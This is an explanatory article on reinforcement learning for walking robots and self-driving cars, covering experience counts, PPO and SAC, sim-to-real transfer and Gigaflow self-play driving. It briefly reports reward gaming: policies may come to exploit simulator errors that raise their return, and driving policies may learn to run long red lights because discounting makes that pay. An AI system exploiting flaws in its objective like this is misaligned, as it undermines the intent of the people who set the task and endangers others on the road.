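# Reinforcement learning for walking robots and self-driving cars: how much experience is needed, and whether simulation can replace real failures

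## Experience, failure and simulation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to make controllers for machines whose best movements nobody knows how to write down, including legged robots and, more recently, self-driving cars. According to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), work on physical robots goes back to the 1990s, but the early tasks were simple, and harder problems became feasible only with large neural networks.

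A robot that learns to walk by trial and error falls over, and a car that learns to drive this way hits things. Every attempt on a real machine uses up time, equipment, energy and often somebody's attention, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, and a failure can damage an object or leave the robot stuck. A simulator avoids these problems but only approximates the world, and how much a machine can learn from failing in simulation is an open question.

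### One robot learning to walk

In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) taught two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk forward at half a metre per second in a physics simulator. Fifty times a second, the controller receives an observation: the positions and velocities of the joints, its own previous action, the readings of a motion sensor in the body, and a few numbers that encode the commanded speed. It returns an action, a set of 12 target angles, one for each leg joint. The function that turns observations into actions, called the policy, is a neural network, and learning changes its weights.

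The learner receives a reward, a single number, after each action. In STRIDE, the reward is high when the robot follows the commanded acceleration and holds the commanded speed. Leaning, twisting and jerky actions reduce it slightly, and a fall subtracts a fixed penalty. The reward doesn't specify how the knees should move. An observation, an action, a reward and the next observation together form a transition, the unit researchers use to count experience. A sequence of transitions forms an episode, which in STRIDE ends after 600 control steps (12 seconds) or when the robot falls.

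A policy that chased only the next reward would do badly, since a lunge forward can look good for a tenth of a second. Learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, set γ to 0.99 for one of the two algorithms that they compared on legged robots. At 50 steps per second, that setting gives a reward two seconds away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

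### What a fall teaches

A fall lowers the return by incurring a penalty and by ending the episode, which removes every reward the robot would have collected afterwards. The second effect is usually larger. In STRIDE, the reward for steady walking at the right speed is at most 0.1 per control step, and a fall incurs a penalty of 2. With γ = 0.99 again, and ignoring the small deductions, walking forever has a value of 10. The value is about 2.7 in a state from which the robot will walk for one more second and then fall, and about −0.9 a fifth of a second before the fall.

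These numbers are unknown at the start of training, so the algorithm has to estimate them. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each state, which is the average return that the current policy will collect from that state onward. The critic learns from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state. After a fall there is no next state, so the target is just the penalty. At first, only the last instant before the impact gets a low value. Later updates also lower the value of the instant before that, because it leads to a state that now has a low value, and the low values spread backwards through the stumble to the misplaced foot that began it. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions that lead to states with higher values.

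This only works if the algorithm distinguishes falls from time limits. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once and reset a robot whenever its base touched the ground, which they counted as a crash. They also reset robots after 20 seconds to keep them moving to new terrain. For these timed resets, they added the critic's estimate of the future rewards that the time limit had cut off. Without this correction, training would treat a robot that was still walking well as if it had just failed.

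Driving can also be learned from rewards for progress and penalties for failure. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles. The cars earn a reward for reaching points along a route and receive a collision penalty that grows with speed. For the half of the cars with the higher collision penalties, a crash with another vehicle also ends the drive, so they earn no further reward.

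Most failures happen early in training. An untrained network produces more or less arbitrary actions, and the algorithm can learn how good an action is only by trying it or a similar one. Two-legged robots fall easily during these trials. In STRIDE, the robots fell about 440 times per run, and across all the runs that learned to walk, 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk. Learning to walk took 12 to 14 minutes of practice, so the robots fell about every two seconds during that time.

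The number of falls depends heavily on the method. Bohlinger and Peters used stiff joint control, which makes the effect of each action more predictable, and trained the algorithm on the left-right mirror image of each transition as well as the original. Without these two measures, learning slowed and the average rose above 2,000 falls, with only half of the runs learning to walk within 83 minutes. These experiments were in simulation, where a robot can be reset instantly and without damage. If standing a real humanoid up again took 30 seconds, 440 falls would add more than three and a half hours to a quarter of an hour of practice, assuming the robot survived them.

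### Fresh data and stored data

How often a machine has to fail depends on how much its algorithm learns from each transition, and common algorithms differ a good deal in this.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has long been the standard choice for legged robots in simulation. It is an on-policy method, meaning it learns only from data the current policy just produced. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. The policy first runs for a batch of steps. For each action in the batch, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in several passes over the same batch.

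Repeated passes over the same batch can change the policy too much. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the favoured direction. On seven simulated tasks, this limit raised the average score from −0.39 to 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. After these passes, PPO discards the batch, because its advantages were estimated for the policy as it was before the update.

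Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy method that stores transitions in a replay buffer and keeps drawing random samples from them long after the policy has changed. Old transitions remain usable because each one records that a certain action in a certain state earned a certain reward and led to a certain next state, which is true whatever the current policy is. SAC's critic estimates the value of each state-action pair, using the action the current policy would take in the recorded next state. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, used SAC to teach a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk without any simulation. Training took 160,000 steps in about 400 episodes, or roughly two hours.

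If the critic in this design overrates an action, the policy moves towards that action, and the error feeds into further estimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) deals with this problem using TD3, a closely related algorithm that trains two critics, uses the lower of their two estimates, and updates the policy less often than the critics. SAC also uses the lower estimate from a pair of critics.

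As and colleagues estimate that reusing old data often cuts the experience needed by a factor of ten, but it takes more computing because the algorithm performs more updates for every transition it collects. In one STRIDE comparison, where the G1 trained without the two helpful measures, doubling the updates per transition from two to four cut the practice needed from 49 minutes to 30. The extra computing is worthwhile on a real robot, where practice is slow and breaks things. In a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once, collecting fresh data can take less computing than the extra updates, so PPO's wasteful use of data hardly matters.

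Off-policy algorithms are usually used on real machines and PPO in simulation, but this division has begun to blur. Sabatini and colleagues got SAC to match PPO's rewards in simulation on seven legged robots, though computing took longer. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead cut the updates to two for every 1,024 new transitions and used larger networks. It beat PPO on humanoids and dexterous hands, roughly matched it on simpler robots, and reduced the training of a walking policy for a real G1 from hours to minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) also uses off-policy algorithms at this scale. These results weaken the case for PPO in simulation but don't change the case for off-policy learning on real machines.

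### Counting experience

Transitions are an awkward unit, because machines make decisions at different rates. Multiplying the number of transitions by the length of one step gives machine time, the time that a single machine would need to live through the same experience. The full budget of a STRIDE run was 250,000 transitions at 50 per second:

250,000 ÷ 50 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

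The Minitaur used fewer transitions and still needed longer, since it averaged only about 22 per second over its two hours.

Machine time is also different from training time, the hours that the computers run. On a real robot, training time can hardly be shorter than machine time, but in simulation it can be much shorter.

| Run | Transitions | Machine time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Minitaur, SAC (Haarnoja and colleagues) | 160,000 | about 2 hours | about 2 hours |
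| Simulated four-legged robots on rough ground, PPO (Rudin and colleagues) | about 147 million | about 34 days | about 20 minutes |
| Simulated cars, PPO (Sisask and colleagues) | about 200 billion | 630 years | 8 to 10 days |

The figure of 147 million assumes 1,500 updates at the middle of the three batch sizes that Rudin and colleagues compared. The 200 billion follows from ten decisions per second. The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the algorithms, but it does show that a phrase like "learns to walk in minutes" can refer to either practice time or computing time. The robot in STRIDE practises for about a quarter of an hour, whereas the minutes in the work of Rudin and colleagues are computing time, during which the simulated robots complete a combined month of practice.

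Experience is also needed to show that a finished policy is safe, and the amount needed depends little on how fast the policy learned. The final STRIDE policies completed every 12-second episode. A hundred such episodes would be 20 minutes of walking, and a robot that falls once an hour on average has about a 72% chance of walking that long without a fall. Rarer failures require longer tests, so proving statistically that a self-driving car is safe is a separate problem from training it.

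### From the simulator to the machine

Simulated experience is useful only if the policy still works outside the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls this the performance gap and defines it as the difference between the policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. It uses "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments, such as friction that the simulator gets wrong, links that bend, or a battery whose voltage drops under load.

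No simulator will ever match the world exactly, and Aljalbout and colleagues argue that it does not have to, provided that the policy tolerates the differences. The best-known way to get such a policy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics and sensing during training. However, training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the return, so if exploiting an error in the simulator raises it, the policy may come to depend on that error.

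A second work titled *Physical AI* (2026) notes that any gap between simulation and reality also grows in closed loop, where each action determines the next observation. If a foot slips a centimetre further than it did in simulation, the robot ends up in a posture that was rare in training, so its next action is a little worse and the posture after that is rarer still. STRIDE would face a gap of this kind on a real robot. It estimates the robot's speed by adding up measured accelerations, and its simulated sensor lacks the noise and bias of a real one. Bohlinger and Peters expect the resulting errors to accumulate in the part of the reward that depends on speed.

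Researchers disagree about whether simulation can replace real failures. Some think it can, as long as the simulated training is varied enough for the policy to work in the real world. Others think efficient algorithms now need so little experience that the machine can learn on its own hardware, which avoids errors in simulated physics. A third group thinks some things can be learned only in real operation, because the world will produce situations that nobody thought to simulate.

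Walking and driving may well call for different answers, because failure is more dangerous in driving. Someone can usually stand a fallen robot up again, with some lost time and joint wear, but a car that fails on a public road may kill somebody.

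## The case for teaching robots to walk in simulation

Simulation has worked best for teaching robots to walk. Simulated falls do no damage, and Tan (2023) adds in *Reinforcement Learning on Legged Robots*, a lecture at Stanford University, that simulation is fast, cheap and scalable. These advantages matter only if the policies also work on real robots. Since 2018, several groups have trained policies entirely in simulation and then run them on real robots, which walked without further training, a result engineers call zero-shot transfer.

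Falls can make it impractical to train a real robot. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, argue that on rocky ground even three to five minutes of practice may be infeasible, because an unprepared policy would fall often and do serious damage. In a simulator, the number of falls hardly matters because they only add some computing. If 4,000 simulated robots each fell about every two seconds, as the humanoids in STRIDE did at first, they would fall about 2,000 times in each second of simulated time. Rudin and colleagues found that their simulation ran about half as fast in the first minutes of training as at the end, when the robots crashed less and the program had fewer contacts and resets to compute.

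### Thousands of robots at once

Most groups now follow the pattern set by Rudin and colleagues. In their setup, one graphics processor (GPU) simulates 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot about as big as a medium-sized dog, and also runs the learning algorithm. Older systems simulated the robots on ordinary processors, and moving the data to the GPU could take far longer than the GPU's own calculations. All 4,096 robots walk on one large landscape of flat ground, slopes, stairs, rough patches and obstacles, and they pass through each other.

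Fifty times a second, each robot's policy receives the body's speed and tilt, the joint angles and joint speeds, its own previous action, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. It returns 12 target angles, one per joint. These go to a simple low-level controller, which works like a spring and a damper at each joint:

torque = Kp × (target angle − current angle) − Kd × joint speed

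Kumar and colleagues set Kp to 55 and Kd to 0.8 on the real Unitree A1, a smaller robot. A joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second then gets a torque of 5.5 − 0.8 = 4.7 newton metres. The policy could also command torques directly, but in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues point out that a policy that sets joint targets can stand at the start of training, whereas one that commands torques falls over.

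The simulator then calculates the motion and the reward. Rudin and colleagues add up nine reward terms. The main one is highest when the robot moves exactly as commanded and drops to 37% of its maximum when the speed is off by half a metre per second. Another does the same for turning. Most of the rest subtract a little for bouncing, tilting, high torques, abrupt changes of target and collisions at the knees or shins, and one rewards longer steps. No term specifies a gait, yet the robots always ended up trotting, with diagonally opposite legs moving together. Some also dragged a leg or carried the body too low, and the team had to adjust the weights of the terms to get a policy suitable for the real robot.

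Penalties can backfire early in training. Kumar and colleagues' robots learned to stay in place because the penalties for moving their joints outweighed the rewards. The team therefore began with the penalties at 3% of their full weight and raised them gradually. Hwangbo and colleagues had already solved the same problem this way.

Rudin and colleagues ended an episode when the robot's body touched the ground. Kumar and colleagues ended it sooner, when the body sank below 28 centimetres, rolled by more than 23 degrees or pitched by more than 11 degrees, so their simulator rarely had to compute the rest of the fall.

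The 4,096 robots each take 24 steps, producing a batch of 98,304 transitions. PPO updates the policy from this batch, and the robots continue from where they were. This cycle repeats 1,500 times. The 24 steps cover only about half a second of walking, and a much shorter stretch would be too short for PPO to identify which actions led to higher rewards. With a fixed batch size, adding robots shortens the stretch each one contributes, which limits how many robots are useful. As robots were added, training time fell almost proportionally up to about 4,000 robots and more slowly after that.

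The terrain gets harder as the robots improve. A robot that walks off the edge of its 8-metre tile starts its next episode on a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half the commanded distance goes back a level. Steps rise from 5 to 20 centimetres and slopes steepen to 25 degrees. By the thousandth update, the robots had reached the top level on every type of terrain. In simulation, the finished policy climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time. The real ANYmal also went up and down stairs, but its laser-scanned map of the ground was poor, which made the policy less reliable at speed, so the team limited it to 0.6 metres per second.

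### Practising under many kinds of physics

A simulator needs a number for the friction of the ground, the mass of each leg, the strength of each motor and much else, and some of those numbers will be wrong. Domain randomisation deals with this by changing what the training maximises. Let μ stand for one complete set of physical parameters, and R(π, μ) for the expected return of policy π under that physics. Ordinary training fixes μ at the engineer's best guess and looks for the policy with the highest R(π, μ). With domain randomisation, the engineer chooses a distribution p over possible parameters, and training looks for the policy with the highest average:

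maximise E[R(π, μ)], with μ drawn from p

Training can approximate this average over p by giving each simulated robot its own draw of μ and basing each update on thousands of robots. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot its own ground friction, between 0.5 and 1.25, and every 10 seconds a push changed its speed by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction.

Because the objective is an average, the best policy can depend on the choice of p. Suppose one gait earns a return of 10 on dry ground and 2 on slippery ground, and a more careful gait earns 7 on both. If a fifth of the draws are slippery, the first gait averages 8.4, which is better than the careful gait. If half are slippery, it averages 6, which is worse. A policy with a high average can also still make the robot fall when the parameters take a combination that is rare under p.

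Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in *Sim-to-Real* using the Minitaur, a robot with eight motors. In simulation, they randomised the robot's mass and motor strength by 20% either way and its inertia by 50%, and also varied the battery voltage, the friction and the delay before sensor readings arrive. They also pushed its body with a force of 130 to 220 newtons every 1.2 seconds. Across a set of simulated test conditions, policies trained this way had returns that varied less than those of policies trained without these changes, but were also lower on average, because the policies had learned to move conservatively.

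The same experiments showed that a policy can transfer better when it receives fewer inputs. In simulation, policies that received only the body's tilt and rotation (4 inputs) did worse than policies that also received the motor angles (12 inputs). On the real robot, the policies with 4 inputs did better. Tan and colleagues think that with 12 inputs, the real readings are less likely to resemble anything from training. When 4 inputs were combined with randomisation, the robot trotted more than three metres in all nine runs of the three best policies and kept its balance for the whole test, which lasted about six seconds.

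### Modelling the motors

Randomisation could not make up for a bad simulator. Tan and colleagues trained three groups of 100 policies: one in a standard physics simulator, one in the same simulator with random shoves, and one with the shoves and a better model of the motors and delays. They then ran the best three policies from each group on the real Minitaur. All nine had done well in simulation, but only those from the third group did about as well on the robot.

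The two errors that mattered most were in how the standard simulator modelled motors and sensor delay. It calculated motor movements that would satisfy the position command at the end of each time step, whereas a real motor's controller reacts to the present angle and speed. With strong control settings, simulated motors could stay stable while real ones oscillated. The team first replaced this model with the equations of an ideal motor, whose torque keeps rising with the current. In a real motor the torque levels off, and the real robot often couldn't lift its feet until the team included that in the model. The simulator also treated sensor readings as instantaneous. On the robot they reached the policy 15 to 19 milliseconds late, which is enough to make a controller oscillate and the robot lose its balance. After the team corrected both errors, the learned gallop reached 1.34 metres per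 second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. It used about 35% less power than an expert-tuned gallop of similar speed.

The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to describe with equations. ANYmal's joints are harder to model because they have gears, springs and several layers of control software between the command and the leg. Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning an equation-based model of these joints without much success, so they trained a neural network on data from the real robot instead. They moved its feet in waves of varying size and speed, pushed it around by hand, and recorded the joints 400 times a second. The robot has 12 identical joints, so less than four minutes of recording gave more than a million samples. The network predicts the torque a joint will produce from its position errors and speeds now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02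 seconds ago.

On motion from the finished walking policies, the network's typical error was just under 1 newton metre, compared with 5.7 for a model that assumed perfect motors. Policies trained in simulation with perfect motors, or with the hand-tuned equations, could not take a single step on the real robot. The policy trained with the network followed speed commands more closely than the best existing controller for ANYmal and used less power. A second policy raised the robot's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. The team used the policies for more than three months without retraining, although the robot gained about two kilograms of equipment and a new joint drive with a spring three times as stiff during that time.

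Later results differ on how much a motor model matters. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, built the same kind of network for the Unitree Go1 and report serious trouble with transfer until they added it. After about three hours of training with the network and 4,096 simulated robots, the real Go1 walked over gravel and sand, and it stumbled but stayed up after three kicks of increasing force. Kumar and colleagues had walked the similar A1 across a wooden floor without fitting any motor model. Speed may explain the difference, because quick movements leave less room for errors in motor timing. The reward Kumar and colleagues used stopped increasing above 0.35 metres per second, while Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained for commands of up to 3 metres per second.

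### Information that only a simulator has

A policy that must work on both ice and carpet, but can't distinguish them, has to use a gait that is tolerable on both. If it could distinguish them, it could use a better gait for each. Nobody can directly measure the friction under each foot of a real robot, but a simulator has the exact value, and training can use it.

In simulation, engineers can train a privileged teacher, a policy that receives the true friction, payload and terrain along with the usual observations. They then train a second policy, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions using only what real sensors can provide, usually including their recent history. The student's task is easier than the teacher's because it can copy the teacher instead of discovering how to walk. Rudin and colleagues credit a design of this kind, which Miki, Lee and others built for ANYmal, with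 outstanding robustness against bad terrain maps, and planned to add it to their own method.

Kumar and colleagues changed the training method so that the robot adapts while it walks. A small network compresses 17 true values describing the physics into eight numbers, which the policy receives as input. The 17 values cover the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground underfoot. Reinforcement learning trains this network and the policy together. Another network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of joint movements and commands. It can do this because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on concrete, or with a sandbag on the robot's back.

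The adaptation module also has to learn from mistakes. If it trained only on recordings of a robot that was given the true values, the recordings would contain only good walking, and the module's estimates would fail as soon as the real robot stumbled. Kumar and colleagues therefore had the simulated robot walk using the module's own estimates, which were useless at first, and trained the module to match the true values. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy runs 100 times a second.

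In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with the module, 76.2% with the true values and 62.4% with domain randomisation alone. The real A1 crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing, got over an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs, and came down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%, although training had included no stairs, vegetation or ground that gives way. It also carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with at most 6.

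These results are good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can handle surfaces the simulator never contained, but weaker evidence of how often the robot falls. Each indoor test had five trials, and a robot that fails one time in five still has a 33% chance of passing all five. This robot was also blind, and a sudden drop on a staircase or several blocked legs at once could still make it fall.

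### Counting the simulated practice

Between 2018 and 2021 the amount of simulated practice grew from hours to months, and the computing it took did not grow with it.

| Work | Robot | Simulated machine time | Training time | Speed compared with real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, 2018 | Minitaur | about 12 hours | 3 to 4½ hours | about 3 times |
| Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019 | ANYmal | 9 days | 4 hours | 54 times |
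| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | ANYmal, rough ground | 34 days | about 20 minutes | about 2,500 times |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2021 | A1, rough ground | 139 days | 24 hours | about 140 times |

Tan and colleagues trained for 7 million steps of roughly 6 milliseconds each. Kumar and colleagues simulated 1.2 billion transitions, which at 100 per second is about four and a half months of practice. Their adaptation module took another 80 million transitions, or nine days of practice, and three more hours of computing.

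The figure for Rudin and colleagues needs some care, because a much lower one is in circulation. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, put it at 80 hours. The original settings give

4,096 robots × 24 steps × 1,500 updates = 147,456,000 transitions

and at 50 transitions per second that is 2.95 million seconds, or 819 hours. Smith and colleagues list 14.7 million samples in their comparison of earlier work, which would indeed take about 82 hours, so a factor of ten seems to have gone missing. The total is also spread thinly. Each simulated robot practises for only 36,000 steps, or 12 minutes, and the month comes from adding up 4,096 of them.

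Practising for 819 hours is feasible in a simulator but not on a real robot. Smith and colleagues wrote their paper to show that far less practice can be enough. The 819 hours also taught the same policy to handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, as well as walking forward on a floor.

### Humanoids in 15 minutes

Humanoids are harder to train than four-legged robots because they have more joints and a smaller base of support. Heavy randomisation makes their training harder still, so it often took several hours. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, which Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues at Amazon published in December 2025, cut this to 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs. The policies control all the joints of the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, the same two humanoids as in STRIDE.

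The simulated humanoids walk on both flat and rough ground and receive a new speed command every 10 seconds. One command in five is to stand still, because a robot that has only practised walking will keep stepping on the spot. The team randomised mass, friction, the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers, and the delay before an action takes effect. For the G1, they also randomised the centre of mass. Each robot is pushed every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version. The episode ends if any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground.

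Reward functions for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, but Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet to a set height, and for every step it stays up. It loses reward for leaning, jerky actions, extreme postures, and feet that cross or point in different directions. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up longer. A team has fewer terms to tune and can test a change of settings in minutes.

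The learning algorithms are FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of the off-policy methods SAC and TD3 adapted to thousands of robots simulated in parallel. Both reuse stored data, which helps here because simulating rough ground is slow enough to hold up training. Seo and colleagues departed from the usual advice by averaging the two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one, which gave better results once they had added a normalisation step that keeps the signals inside the networks at a steady scale.

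To compare the algorithms with PPO, the team trained each one on the same tasks and the same GPU, and plotted how well the robots followed the commanded speed against training time. Both off-policy algorithms learned much faster than PPO on the G1 and the T1. The gap was clearest with the frequent pushes, which PPO struggled to handle. The comparison was over training time, so it doesn't show that PPO would end up with a worse policy if it ran for long enough.

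The team then ran policies from these experiments on a real G1 and a real T1. The G1 also performed movements copied from recordings of people, including dancing for more than two minutes, lifting a box and pushing. The dance took more computing, with 16,384 simulated robots on four data-centre GPUs. These demonstrations show that 15 minutes of training can produce a humanoid policy that walks outside the simulator, but the team gave no count of trials or falls, so the results can't be compared with the success rates for the A1.

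The amount of practice in the 15 minutes is also unknown, because the paper doesn't give the number of robots or steps for the walking runs. It must be large, though, since with as many robots as in the dance runs, each simulated second would add about four and a half hours of experience.

### What the real robot is still needed for

However, none of these teams worked in simulation alone. Seo and colleagues describe the usual process as a loop in which engineers train a policy, run it on the robot, find an error in the simulator, correct it and train again, until the policy is reliable. Most of the simulators also used real measurements from the start. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart to weigh its pieces. Hwangbo and colleagues needed their four minutes of motor data, and Rudin and colleagues based the noise in their simulated sensors on measurements of the real ones.

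The evidence supports the claim that the policies did not have to learn from real falls, but not the broader claim that they needed no real data. The real data came from weighing parts, from scripted leg movements or from a robot that could already walk, and there was little of it compared with months of simulated practice. The policies also needed little time on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues obtained their published results on the second day of hardware experiments, and their policy for getting up after a fall worked on the first attempt.

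Faster training shortens each round of correction. Ten rounds take 60 hours of computing if each training run lasts six hours, but two and a half hours if each lasts 15 minutes. Training times are still falling. In *FastDSAC*, Lu, Dun and colleagues (2026) continue the work on off-policy training for humanoids, aiming to keep the policy network able to learn. *nanoG1* (2026), a walking policy for the G1, trains from scratch in 58.9 seconds on one GPU, down from 6.1 hours for its first version. Its public demonstration runs on simulated physics in a web browser, so it doesn't show whether the policy transfers to a real robot. At that training speed, the test on the robot is the slowest part of each round.

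The loop can only correct errors that show up in a test. Smith and colleagues argue that engineers cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet, and that a policy is limited by what it practised. A policy can go somewhat beyond its practice, as the A1 did on stairs and sand, but the limit is real, since the A1 also failed at times on the same stairs. Tan acknowledges in a lecture that some physical effects are hard to model and that no simulator can capture the variety of the real world. Tan proposes starting with large-scale simulation, then adding rapid adaptation of the kind Kumar and colleagues built, and finishing with careful further training on the real robot. The robot would still fall now and then during that last stage, but it would already be able to walk when the stage began.

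## The case for teaching cars to drive in simulation

Simulation is even more attractive for driving than for walking, because a car that fails in traffic endangers other people. But a driving simulator has more to reproduce, because other drivers brake, swerve or pull ahead in response to the car, while a hillside stays the same whatever a walking robot does.

Engineers can program simulated traffic with rules, replay recordings of real traffic, or train a model on the recordings. Rules tend to make all the drivers behave alike, and a replayed car follows its recorded path even when the learner is in the way. In self-play, copies of the policy drive all the cars, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Every car gathers experience, and only computing power limits how much. The case for self-play is that enough of this practice produces competent driving without recordings of human drivers.

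*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for teaching cars to drive in simulation. It describes Gigaflow, a simulator and training system built at Apple.

### A world of boxes and lanes

Gigaflow simulates driving with simple shapes instead of images. A road is a chain of flat four-sided tiles, each a metre long, and a road user is a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed. The roads come from eight artificial maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total, which the program stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, all heading for random destinations, and eight GPUs run 38,400 worlds at once.

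During training, the policy chooses an action every 0.3 seconds. Its observation includes the car's own speed, steering and place in the lane; the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights; and the size, position and velocity of the 20 nearest road users. It doesn't include where those road users are going. Each of the 12 possible actions combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

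The same network, with three million weights, controls every simulated road user. They range in size from a pedestrian to a large van, and the network receives the dimensions and handling of the one it is controlling. It learns to squeeze a narrow vehicle past an obstacle and to turn a long one in several moves.

Randomised rewards give the traffic its variety. Each road user earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint or its destination, and a collision costs

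α + 0.1v

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3, drawn afresh for each road user in each episode. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a collision costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most careful one 4. The penalties for leaving the road, running a red light, driving against the traffic and braking harshly have random weights too. The network receives its own weights as inputs, so it learns a whole range of driving styles, and an engineer can later pick one by setting those inputs. It doesn't receive anyone else's weights, and therefore has to allow for a neighbour who may not stop at the light.

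Real drivers also make mistakes that no reward explains. To imitate these mistakes, the team made up to 5% of the road users temporarily blind to other vehicles and made up to 10% brake sharply at random. The policy drove among these faulty drivers but did not learn from their data.

A driving policy can learn to run long red lights because later rewards count for less. The longer the light lasts, the less the driver gains by waiting, and at some point running the light gives a higher total reward despite the penalty. The team therefore kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less. The trained policy still waited at the much longer lights in tests.

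### Dropping the uneventful steps

Gigaflow trains with PPO, which updates the policy using each action's advantage, the difference between the outcome and the critic's prediction. On an empty straight road, the critic soon predicts the outcome almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero and the step changes the policy very little. As training progresses, such steps come to make up most of the data.

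The team used advantage filtering to discard transitions with advantages near zero before the part of the update that takes the most computation. The program keeps a running average of the largest advantage, positive or negative, in recent batches, and drops every transition whose advantage is within 1% of that average from zero in either direction. If the average is 4, it drops transitions with advantages between −0.04 and 0.04. This removed about 80% of all transitions and raised the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second, which cut the time for a run of a trillion steps from about 22 days to under 10.

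Filtering also improved the driving, though Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had expected it only to speed up training. In shorter comparison runs, the version trained without filtering levelled off at a clearly lower score on one set of test routes and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

The full run comprised a trillion transitions:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.3 seconds ≈ 9,500 years

In that time, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres at an average of about 19 km/h. Renting the computers costs less than $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run would cost under $8,000. The run contains about 100,000 times as much practice as the month in which Rudin and colleagues' robots learned to climb stairs.

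The team measured the effect of this driving by testing the policy at several stages of training on a blocked highway where several lanes had to merge into one.

| Transitions | Driving time | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | about 1 year | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | about 10 years | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | about 48 years | Merging begins, though cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
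| 10 billion | about 95 years | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | about 950 years | All cars get through without incident |

A harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of vehicles to merge without traffic lights, took the full trillion. So basic control of the car came early, and most of the experience went into learning to deal with other drivers.

### Tests in other simulators

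The team then ran the finished policy, without further training, in three simulators from other groups. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan and Waymax recreate scenes of 8 to 14 seconds from recorded real traffic and let the policy drive one of the cars. The other cars start where the real ones were, then follow a simple formula to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead.

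Gigaflow beat the best earlier result on all three benchmarks, each time against a system built or trained for that benchmark. It averaged 94.7 against 88.3 over three sets of CARLA routes, and scored 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. The team devised the overall Waymax score because there is no official one, but Gigaflow also collided in fewer Waymax scenes, 0.43% compared with 4.59% for the best earlier policy. The CARLA result is a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar roads than the other two, because Gigaflow had trained on variants of CARLA's maps.

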